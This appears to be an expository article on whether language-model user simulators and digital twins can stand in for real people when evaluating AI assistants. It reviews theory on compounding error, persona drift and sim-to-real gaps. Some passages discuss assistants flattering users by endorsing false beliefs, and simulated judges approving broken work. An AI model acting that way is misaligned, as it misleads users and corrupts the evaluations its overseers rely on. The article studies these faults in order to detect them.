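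Unlike the usual imitator, a developer can run the assistant as often as it likes to see how it answers any message. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if a learner knows how its environment responds, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the growth falls from T² to at most T^1.5. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. But the nurse's environment also includes people like her manager and her sister, and the developer can't test their responses this way.

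### Two results about length

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate for single steps. The way the learner was trained can give a better guarantee. Language models are usually trained on *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training minimizes the *logarithmic loss*, which is −log p for each token in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so minimizing the total loss is equivalent to fitting whole conversations at once.

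Dylan Foster and colleagues used this fact in 2024 to find conditions under which length does no harm. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Let D be the Hellinger distance between real and simulated conversations, which is zero when every possible conversation is equally likely under both. Suppose a developer picks the best of |Π| candidate models, using n recorded conversations, and one of the candidates is exactly right. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

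D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound on D does not depend on T, the number of turns. For any way of scoring conversations from 0 to 1, the average score under the simulator differs from the true average by at most D. With a million candidates, 10,000 conversations and δ = 0.05, D is at most 0.058, whether each conversation has 10 turns or 1,000.

This result is compatible with the T² results because the assumptions differ. The score here covers the whole conversation and never exceeds 1, whereas the quadratic bound allows a loss of 1 at every turn. The number of candidates must also be limited. If a person followed a separate rule at each turn, with k possibilities each time, there would be k^T candidates, and log |Π| would grow in proportion to T. The most demanding condition is that one candidate must be exactly right.

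Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens without that last condition, when no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the real person exactly. This is called *misspecification*. They give examples in which the best available model is at a squared distance of ε² from the truth, but training with the logarithmic loss produces one at a squared distance of order ε²T, up to a constant maximum, even with unlimited data. They also prove that no next-token objective, meaning one that adds up a separate loss for each step, can avoid amplification at least proportional to T in the worst case.

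How bad this is depends on the size of the original mismatch. Because D² grows in proportion to T, the error that the guarantee allows on a score between 0 and 1 grows with the square root of T, which is still much slower than quadratic growth. Suppose the best model has D² = 0.001, which allows a score error of about 0.03. Leaving constants aside, the allowed error for the trained model would be about 0.1 over 10 steps, 0.3 over 100 and 1 over 1,000, at which point the guarantee is worthless. The steps are tokens rather than turns, so a single long reply takes a hundred or more.

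The theorem about all next-token objectives is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because the original mismatch in the case that proves it is only 2^−T. Multiplying that by T still leaves a negligible error in any long conversation. Rohatgi and colleagues describe finding a stronger case as an open question. Their examples for the ordinary logarithmic loss, which developers mostly use, don't have this weakness.

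Other methods, such as the ρ-estimator, could avoid the amplification in principle. The ρ-estimator compares candidate models by their probabilities for whole conversations, using a function that keeps any single conversation from dominating the result. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's, however long the conversations are. But it has to compare every candidate with every other, which is impractical for a large model. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can come close to this performance, even for a simple family of language models. The data contain the information needed to avoid amplification, but extracting it would take too much computation.

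### Why models of people are misspecified

The second result applies to models of people. The nurse's next message depends on things like how she slept and what her sister said on the phone, and a simulator that receives only her messages doesn't have this information. A large enough model might match the range of messages that nurses with her record would send, but it would still not match what this nurse would send, given what was on her mind.

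Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study an imitator that can't see everything its expert sees. In their model, each observation has a probability δ of misleading the imitator about the true state. If the hidden state changes unpredictably at each step, earlier observations don't help, and after T steps even the best possible imitator differs from the expert by at least order δT, up to a constant maximum. With δ = 0.01, it could be thoroughly wrong after around 100 steps. If the hidden state develops predictably, the evidence accumulates and the total error can stay at order δ however many steps there are. A simulator with a long record can therefore learn that the nurse has always hated night shifts, but not how she felt on a particular Tuesday.

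They also ran experiments with simulated walking bodies, in which an expert had full information and the imitators did not. As they lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps, the error of plain imitation rose strongly, even after they adjusted for length and single-step accuracy, while DAgger's error rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little effect of length in similar tasks where the imitator could match the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. If that holds for simulating the nurse, collecting more of her messages would not fix the problem.

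*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that can't fully replicate the behaviour it imitates must make some mistakes, so it needs to interact with its environment as well as study recordings. A simulator can practise with the assistant, but someone still has to decide which of the simulator's mistakes matter.

A person's record may also contain noise that the evaluator doesn't want to reproduce. A counterfactual evaluator might aim at what the nurse would say when rested, while some of her messages come from the end of a night shift. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this as an expert whose action is replaced by noise a fraction η of the time. Over T steps, a learner that has only recordings can need (1 − η)^−(T+2) times as much data to recover the clean expert. With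 5% noise, the factor is about 1.9 over 10 steps and 187 over 100, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like. Questioning the noisy expert in the situations the learner itself reaches avoids this growth. In one test, adding 31 numbers with 20% noise, the paper's version of that method reached perfect accuracy, while learning from recordings failed completely. But like DAgger, the method requires questioning the nurse, who is unavailable.

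### A wrong transcript can give the right verdict

These results mostly concern the transcript, the sequence of things the simulated person says and does, but a developer judging an AI needs only the final verdict. Rohatgi and colleagues give the exact relation between the two for scores between 0 and 1. Across all possible scoring rules, the largest error in the average score equals the *total variation distance* between real and simulated transcripts, the largest difference in the probability of any event. An accurate distribution of transcripts therefore guarantees an accurate average score, provided the scoring rule is right. Errors in the distribution do harm only if the verdict depends on what the simulator got wrong.

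Errors in what a simulated person says often don't change the final verdict. The simulated nurse may complain about parking when the real one would have complained about the rota, and both may still approve of the move for the same reasons. A clear verdict also leaves room for error. If approval means a score above 50 and the real nurse would give 80, the simulator's score can be 29 points too low and still give the right answer. When the developer wants an average over many users, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, though errors in a shared direction do not.

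Suppose that errors occur independently at the earlier rate of 1% per turn, and that only one error in fifty affects the verdict. The chance of at least one error that affects the verdict is then about 2% over 100 turns, but about 27% over the nurse's year of 1,560 turns. A longer interaction is more likely to contain such an error, even when most errors are harmless and none leads to another. For example, a simulator could get 1,559 turns right but miss the one in which the nurse learns that her sister is ill.

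In *AppWorld-UL*, a test of AI agents, changing the language model that played the user changed an agent's two completion scores only slightly (standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points). *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a larger difference between simulated and real users. Agents left out required information or included the wrong information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, against 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of real people. Stable scores across simulators are therefore weak evidence that the simulators are accurate, since several language models can make the same mistakes about people.

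Both tests used tasks with checkable answers. The nurse's verdict is an opinion, and the simulator has to predict it after predicting the year, so it could get the verdict wrong even if its transcript of the year were perfect. A developer could skip the simulated year by giving the simulator the real record and asking once what the nurse, as she was in January, would conclude from it. Errors wouldn't build up from turn to turn, but the judge would then be the nurse as she was at the start.

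## Do simulated users behave like real people through a whole conversation?

The bounds on compounding error show how badly a simulator could do, but not how well current language models imitate a person. Researchers test this in two ways. In a free-running test, the simulator holds a whole conversation, so its errors can compound. In a next-message test, researchers give the simulator the history of a real conversation and compare its next message with the one the person wrote. Next-message tests allow a cleaner comparison because the person and the simulator respond to the same history, but they can't show what a simulator does after its own mistakes.

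### Drifting out of character

Over a conversation, a simulator can gradually stop behaving like the person it was told to play. This is called *persona drift*. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that as the conversation gets longer, the model gives less weight to the persona description at the start.

Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest segment on an 18-item questionnaire about ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 54, without seeing the description of the student. Without measures to prevent drift, the average score fell from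 27.5 in the first segment to 7.6 in the last. The study had no real students for comparison, and they might also show fewer symptoms as a chat goes on, but by the end the models showed few signs of the ADHD they were supposed to portray.

Repeating the whole description during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The best method slowed it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the first segment and write specific instructions for the next reply. With this method, the score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, mostly in the first eight turns, before any correction could take effect.

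Another way to measure drift is to ask the simulator fixed questions alongside the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked about the person's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, then repeated the questions during it. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, E(A), so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. Drift at turn t is then

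1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation and Aₜ the answer after turn t. The measure is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can miss drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models described their persona correctly when asked, while their behaviour in open conversation moved away from it. A simulator could still give an accurate account of the nurse after it had stopped talking like her.

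Luo and Laban also looked for *echoing*, in which one speaker takes on the other's role. When the models were given the history in the usual format, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which models were talking. The researchers then relabelled the history so that each model's input marked its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. In conversations of up to 20 messages, the annotators then found no echoing, and drift fell on most measures. Echoing is a serious fault in a counterfactual evaluator because a simulated nurse who starts to talk like the assistant looks just like a nurse the assistant has persuaded.

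### Training a simulator to stay in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep its persona through conversations of 10 to 60 turns. They had noticed, for example, that a simulated patient with depression could become cheerful after a few turns with a simulated therapist. They scored consistency in three ways: whether each message fits the persona description, whether it fits the simulator's earlier messages, and whether questions about the person have the same answers in the conversation as in the description.

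These scores can differ widely. In open-ended conversation, an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.99 out of 1 for fitting its own earlier messages but only 0.62 for fitting the description, so it played a coherent person who often wasn't the one described. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding messages that fit the description. The score for fitting the description rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients, and it stayed high in longer conversations. Language models judged consistency in training and in most of the evaluation, though a small test with human raters supported the result.

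A simulator can stay in character and still fail to predict how a person changes over time. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds and that their method may penalise justified changes. In the running example, the nurse's wish to leave would have risen from 40 to 50 over the year without any assistant, but a perfectly consistent simulator would still put her at 40 in December. Consistency training therefore pushes a simulator towards the starting-state baseline, even if the developer wanted to simulate the nurse as she would have been without the AI. The corrections that Leins and colleagues tested have the same effect, because they steer the simulator back to its behaviour in the first four turns.

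A developer can instead train on records of how real people behave. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, fine-tuned three large models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then had the models simulate whole meetings. They measured drift with a classifier that guessed which participant each utterance was meant to come from, comparing its accuracy on the first and last tenth of each simulation. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the GPT model, 10 for Qwen and 4 for LLaMA. With basic fine-tuning, it fell by 5 points for GPT and 9 for LLaMA, and rose by 10 for Qwen. Fine-tuning clearly made the GPT model more stable, but the results for the other two are mixed.

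Fine-tuning made the simulated speakers more recognisable overall, but the classifier still picked the intended speaker for only 23% to 31% of utterances. Yet when crowdworkers saw a real and a simulated excerpt of four turns each, they identified the real one only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The models imitated public meetings in general much better than they imitated particular speakers. They also saw only the last 1,024 tokens of each discussion, which is several hundred words, while the real meetings averaged more than 11,000. A simulated councillor therefore had no access to what she had said an hour earlier, and a nurse simulated this way would lose her reasons for wanting to leave once the conversation ran past that limit.

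### Simulated and real customers with the same task

Even a simulator that never drifts is useful only if the character it plays behaves like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 451 people and 31 simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Each person played a customer in a chat with an AI agent and had one of 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

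The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two cover the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, against 29% for people, and polite ones in 49%, against 15%. Most general-purpose simulators also overstated the agent's success. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

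Neither specialised training nor a revised prompt closed the gap. Four smaller models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The simulators' ratings were unreliable too. GPT-5.1 rated conversations more favourably than people did on qualities such as how human the agent seemed, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had finished the task.

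*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the same benchmark's retail tasks. The agent's success rates with simulated and American users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across levels of difficulty. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulator can be a much better stand-in for some people than for others. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing one Claude model with a newer one as the simulated customer raised an unchanged agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

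Simulated users also led to both underestimates and overestimates of the agent's success with real people. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of this difference may be chance, because five attempts are too few to establish how hard a task is. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the user alone in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Simulated users followed their instructions more precisely, so the agent had fewer misunderstandings to deal with.

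### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

When people play customers in an experiment, the researcher gives them a goal, such as booking a flight. They never wanted the flight themselves, so they can't lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid.

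Chen ran a next-message test at up to three points in each of 374 conversations. A language model rated the real and simulated messages on the same five-step scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 steps higher than the real ones on average. For those who never paid, they scored 0.40 steps higher. Customers who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

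Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive removed most of the average error. But the gap between the two groups barely changed, from 0.30 steps to 0.29, because the simulator became too reluctant when simulating buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which users it should portray that way.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One is about to write "Busy" and never pay, and the other is about to ask the price and then pay. Even a perfect simulator can't tell them apart, so it should write each message half the time. It will then seem too keen for the first customer and not keen enough for the second, as Chen's instructed simulator did. The remaining gap may therefore be partly due to information missing from the conversation, like the hidden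 causes behind the nurse's messages.

Two of Chen's other results do not have this problem. Without the extra instruction, the simulated customers were too keen on average across both groups. They also overreacted to sales pitches, which the simulator could see. After a pitch, real customers seemed to be considering a purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%, while after a neutral question the figures were almost equal. If simulated nurses behaved like these simulated customers, a developer would overestimate how well pressing someone to resign works.

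### How people react when an assistant agrees or disagrees

To predict influence, a simulator has to change its behaviour when the assistant does, and by about as much as a person would. A simulator could object as often as real users do overall and still fail at this if its objections came at the wrong moments.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared simulated users with real ones using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants. Huang selected assistant replies that clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A language model labelled whether the user's next message pushed back, meaning that it doubted or rejected what the assistant had written or insisted on the user's own view. Simulators wrote their own next message from the same conversation history. The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements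 that both the real and the simulated user replied to.

| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

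The Claude rows come from a smaller, exploratory test on 200 conversations. The rates for real people in each simulator's own sample were within about one point of those shown. Luna reacted to a challenge and an endorsement at the same rate. Sonnet and Opus came close to the difference real people showed between the two, but pushed back more than twice as often as real people overall. Haiku's rates were nearest to those of real people, but its sample is too small to show whether it was as sensitive to that difference as they were.

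Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if a model judged the position correct and 58.1% if it judged the position incorrect. The figures for real people were 7.2% and 12.2%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong instead of sticking to the user's opinion.

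This error would make flattery look much safer than it is. Suppose an assistant endorses a user's false belief five times, and the user pushes back on each endorsement independently, at the rates above. A real person would accept all five 52% of the time, and Luna only about 1% of the time. A developer who relied on Luna would conclude that users quickly correct a sycophantic assistant. Chen's simulator erred in the opposite direction by reacting too favourably to sales pressure. The same correction would therefore not work for every kind of influence.

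If simulated users push back more than real people by a constant amount, as Sonnet and Opus do, this would matter less to a developer who only wanted to compare two assistants' next replies, because it would affect both equally. It matters more in a longer conversation, because each extra objection can start an error that grows over later turns.

The size of Luna's error is less certain than the table suggests. Luna replied that the assistant had misunderstood the request after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang did not count these replies as pushback, but about half of Luna's seemed to be insistence in other words. Counting those as pushback would reduce Luna's shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Huang also did not randomise which users met a challenge, so the people and topics in the two groups may differ.

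Showing Luna real examples of how users had responded to similar replies did not make it more sensitive. In an exploratory test, telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored a realistic difference. But these instructions worked mostly by stopping Luna from correcting the user's own position, and it still pushed back against 41.3% of endorsements of incorrect positions.

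### Where simulators work well

Simulators can be useful for comparing assistants on average. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. The conversations averaged about seven turns and took more than 20 minutes. The researchers then had simulated users do the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants in those conversations.

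With a basic prompt, these ratings had a rank correlation with people's own ratings of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents, where 1 would mean the same order. Adding a detailed profile of each user, including what they knew and how long their messages were, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. This cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. Those correlations are high enough to give a developer a useful first ranking of assistants.

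The result is weaker evidence about individuals. Dou and colleagues calculated the correlations over 27 groups of conversations, which averages out much of the variation between people. That variation was large, since two people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant gave it different ratings in 85.3% of cases. The researchers also drew each profile from the conversation that the simulator would reproduce. Someone simulating the year the nurse would have had without an assistant would have no record of that year to draw on.

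A high score for realism can also hide serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulators, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work, and checked which measures of quality got worse. Three earlier sets of measures, including the one from *SimulatorArena*, each detected five or six of the ten. The combined scores from these sets were even higher for simulators that approved broken work, a particularly bad fault in a judge of AI. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had designed them in response to these gaps. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked agents best, but a different one was better at matching how users behave as a group and at preserving what each individual wanted.

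### From one sitting to a year

Most of these results come from short conversations with a clear task. Chen's sales chats had a median of 16 turns, and both Chen and Huang tested only the next message. Abdulhai and colleagues' 60-turn conversations are among the longest, but at 30 exchanges a week the nurse would reach that length within two weeks. She would also sleep, work and talk to other people in between, whereas the simulated conversations ran without a break. Abdulhai and colleagues leave consistency across several sessions to later research.

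A developer could extend the next-message test to a whole year without waiting for a simulator to run that long. The simulator would predict the nurse's next message from her real messages up to November, and the developer could check whether its errors were larger than in February. This would show whether it still predicts her messages accurately as she changes. But by November, ten months with the assistant would have influenced what she writes, so a simulator could pass the test by learning to predict the influenced nurse.

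## How well can one person's judgement be predicted, now and years later?

A counterfactual evaluator has to predict the nurse's verdict as well as her side of the conversation. Researchers study this kind of prediction with *digital twins*, simulators built from one person's answers and tested on that person's answers to other questions.

### Twins built from surveys and interviews

For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and much else. They gave a language model most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from 17 tasks such as classic experiments on biased reasoning. At least two weeks after the original sessions, the same people did those tasks again. For answers on a numerical scale, accuracy is

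1 − |prediction − answer| / range,

and for yes-or-no answers it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The twins scored 71.7% on average. People's own second answers scored 81.7% against their first, and random guessing scored 59.2%.

Toubia and colleagues divide the twins' score by the people's and report that the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. This makes the twins look better than they are, because random guessing would reach 72% on the same measure. The twins covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency.

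*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses a more personal record, collected from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and views, and they also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. With only demographic facts, it matched the person's answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than always picking the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview it reached 69.4%, and with the interview and survey answers together 72.8%. When people were asked the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

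A detailed record therefore helps considerably in predicting attitudes. It did not help predict choices in economic games played for real money, where the average error was about the same as with demographic facts alone. The nurse's verdict on her move is partly an attitude but also involves a choice with real consequences, so the better result for attitudes may not apply to her.

The accuracy of predictions also depends on the kind of record a model is given. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's social media posts and asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, which often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with extreme traits. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found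 that a person's most relevant survey answers worked nearly as well as the full set. A developer would probably learn more by asking the nurse in January about her job, her money and her ties to the city than by collecting everything she has written.

### Why accuracy and correlation tell different stories

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to judging job offers. They compared each person's answers with their digital twin's. Accuracy is the same measure as before, from 0 to 1. Correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

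| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they did raise the correlation. In an example adapted from the paper, two nurses of the same age and background rate their wish to leave at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full records predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the models are equally accurate, but only the second predicts which nurse wants to leave more.

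Conversely, if nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model that always predicts that answer will be very accurate even though it doesn't distinguish between people. A counterfactual evaluator has to distinguish this nurse from other nurses and also correctly predict whether she would approve or disapprove.

With a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. One of the 19 studies asked 999 people about their preferences at work, which makes it similar to the nurse's case. On work-life balance, the average answer was 3.36 for people and 3.33 for twins. Yet when one person's twin scored a point higher than another's, the person scored only 0.11 points higher on average. A developer who compared only the averages would have missed how poorly the twins predicted differences between people.

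Better language models may not solve this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1 and found no overall improvement. They also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the full records and real answers of up to 650 other participants, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what determined people's new answers was therefore either missing from their 500 earlier answers or too hard to learn from a sample that size. Zhang and Ma later ran the original *Twin-2K-500* tests on several other models and got similar results. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30.

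A counterfactual evaluator also has to predict how a person's opinion would differ in different circumstances. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, how well twins did this depended on the question. In the study of job preferences, whether an algorithm or a person screened the applicants affected twins' willingness to apply about as much as people's. But people rated the firm's hiring policy 0.30 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm did the screening, while their twins rated it only 0.04 points less fair. In a study of news sharing, the twins overreacted. The number of likes on an article moved people's willingness to share it by 0.39 points on average and their twins' by 0.99. Without real data on how people respond to a particular change, a developer wouldn't know which way to correct the prediction.

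### Self-consistency as a ceiling

People sometimes change their answers for no lasting reason, so no simulator can match every answer. Researchers therefore often treat *self-consistency*, the rate at which people give the same answer when asked again, as an upper limit on prediction accuracy.

A person's self-consistency, or how often they give the same verdict twice, is a useful yardstick for a simulator of their judgement, but a simulator can exceed it. Suppose the nurse would approve of her move on 80% of days and regret it on the other 20%, depending on how she slept. Two verdicts from separate days would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulator that always predicted approval would be right 80% of the time. A simulator that falls short of a person's self-consistency may therefore be further from the best possible prediction than the gap suggests.

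Park and colleagues also estimated how strongly their simulations' answers would correlate with people's if neither side's answers varied at random. The estimated correlation was 0.74 for questions with ordered answers and 0.82 for yes-or-no questions, where 1 would be perfect. People's inconsistency explains part of the error, but the simulations were also wrong about people's stable opinions.

When the nurse's two answers are two weeks apart, most disagreement between them probably comes from mood, attention and guesswork. If they were a year apart, some would also come from changes in her judgement, so even a simulator that reproduced her January answers perfectly would predict her December answers less well.

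### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to people who had rated AI models in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four anonymous models side by side. They did this four times, on different themes such as a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models each time.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in simulation, with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions contained the profile the person had provided in 2023, which included demographic facts, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted an AI to behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

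To compare two rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ. Four models make six pairs, and if the rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, then

τ = (C − D)/6.

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. To measure self-consistency, the researchers turned the scores people gave the models into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same people gave directly.

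| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order as the person's | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |
| Simulator reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Simulator holding its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The simulators were far better at predicting averages. Across all participants, the estimated popularity of the four models correlated with the human result at 0.99 when the simulator read real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. The simulator that read real conversations reversed the top two models, but real people only slightly preferred one to the other.

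The simulators' bias toward the first model listed helps explain the difference. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People only slightly preferred the last position. The researchers shuffled the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted individual rankings.

The results for individuals are even weaker than a comparison with random ranking suggests. Based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, someone who always guessed the most popular model would correctly pick a person's favourite about a third of the time. The simulator that held its own conversations did no better. A developer could use this simulator to choose which of four assistants to release, but not to predict which one a particular nurse would prefer.

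The study used a simple method, a written profile and a 2024 model, so it doesn't show the best a simulator could do. It also can't show how much the two-year gap hurt the predictions, because the self-consistency figure comes from a single session and the researchers did not run the simulators on fresh profiles for comparison. When participants saw their 2023 statements, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests their preferences were stable, though people may readily agree with their own words, and 46.8% made edits when they had the chance.

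The study also tested the value of old personal data more directly. The researchers had trained one model to adapt to each participant's ratings from 2023 and another on everyone's ratings pooled. Two years later, people scored the personalised model only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale and did not rank it significantly higher at the end. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences about AI responses may be largely the same. People probably disagree more about whether to leave a job, so an old record of someone's opinions might be more useful there, but it would also be more likely to go out of date.

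### Holding a conversation and judging it

A simulated verdict can be wrong because the simulated events were unrealistic or because the simulator judged them differently from the person. Both kinds of error were probably present in PRISM-X, because the simulator did better when given real conversations but still agreed with people much less than they agreed with themselves.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, separated the two using recordings from CANDOR, a collection of video calls between strangers. After each call, both people rated how much they liked the other from 1 to 7. The researchers chose 355 calls involving 710 different people and built an AI twin of each person from that person's other calls, using facts about them, personality scores and excerpts of their speech. Each pair's twins then had four simulated conversations. A language model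 rated how much each twin liked its partner, and the researchers compared these ratings with the real people's.

Ratings from simulated meetings correlated at 0.277 with the real ratings of how much a pair liked each other on average. When the same model read the transcript of the real call, the correlation was 0.321, which was not a statistically significant difference. Replacing the simulated conversation with one between another pair's twins removed the correlation, so the simulated conversations carried information about how well two strangers would get on.

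That is impressive given that the meeting never took place, but even the real transcript allowed only a weak prediction. A statistical model that used questionnaires and each person's past ratings reached 0.330 without any conversation. The 0.277 also comes from an exploratory second round, after the researchers had improved the method. The first round, which they had planned before seeing any results, gave 0.231.

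The twins were worse at predicting their owners' judgements. A twin's rating had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.24 with its owner's, only about 0.08 higher than its correlation with the other person's. So the twins mostly captured whether the meeting had gone well for both people. Where the two people had given different ratings, the twins identified who liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, not clearly better than chance. The twins rated the real calls, so unrealistic conversation can't explain these results.

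Ye and colleagues tried several remedies. Training the twins to talk more like their owners lowered accuracy, partly because those twins kept repeating whole sentences. Giving a twin its owner's average past rating made it less harsh, raising its average rating from about 4.5 to 5.7, close to the human average of 6.0. But the twin then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's average, the correlation between its ratings and its owner's fell to almost zero.

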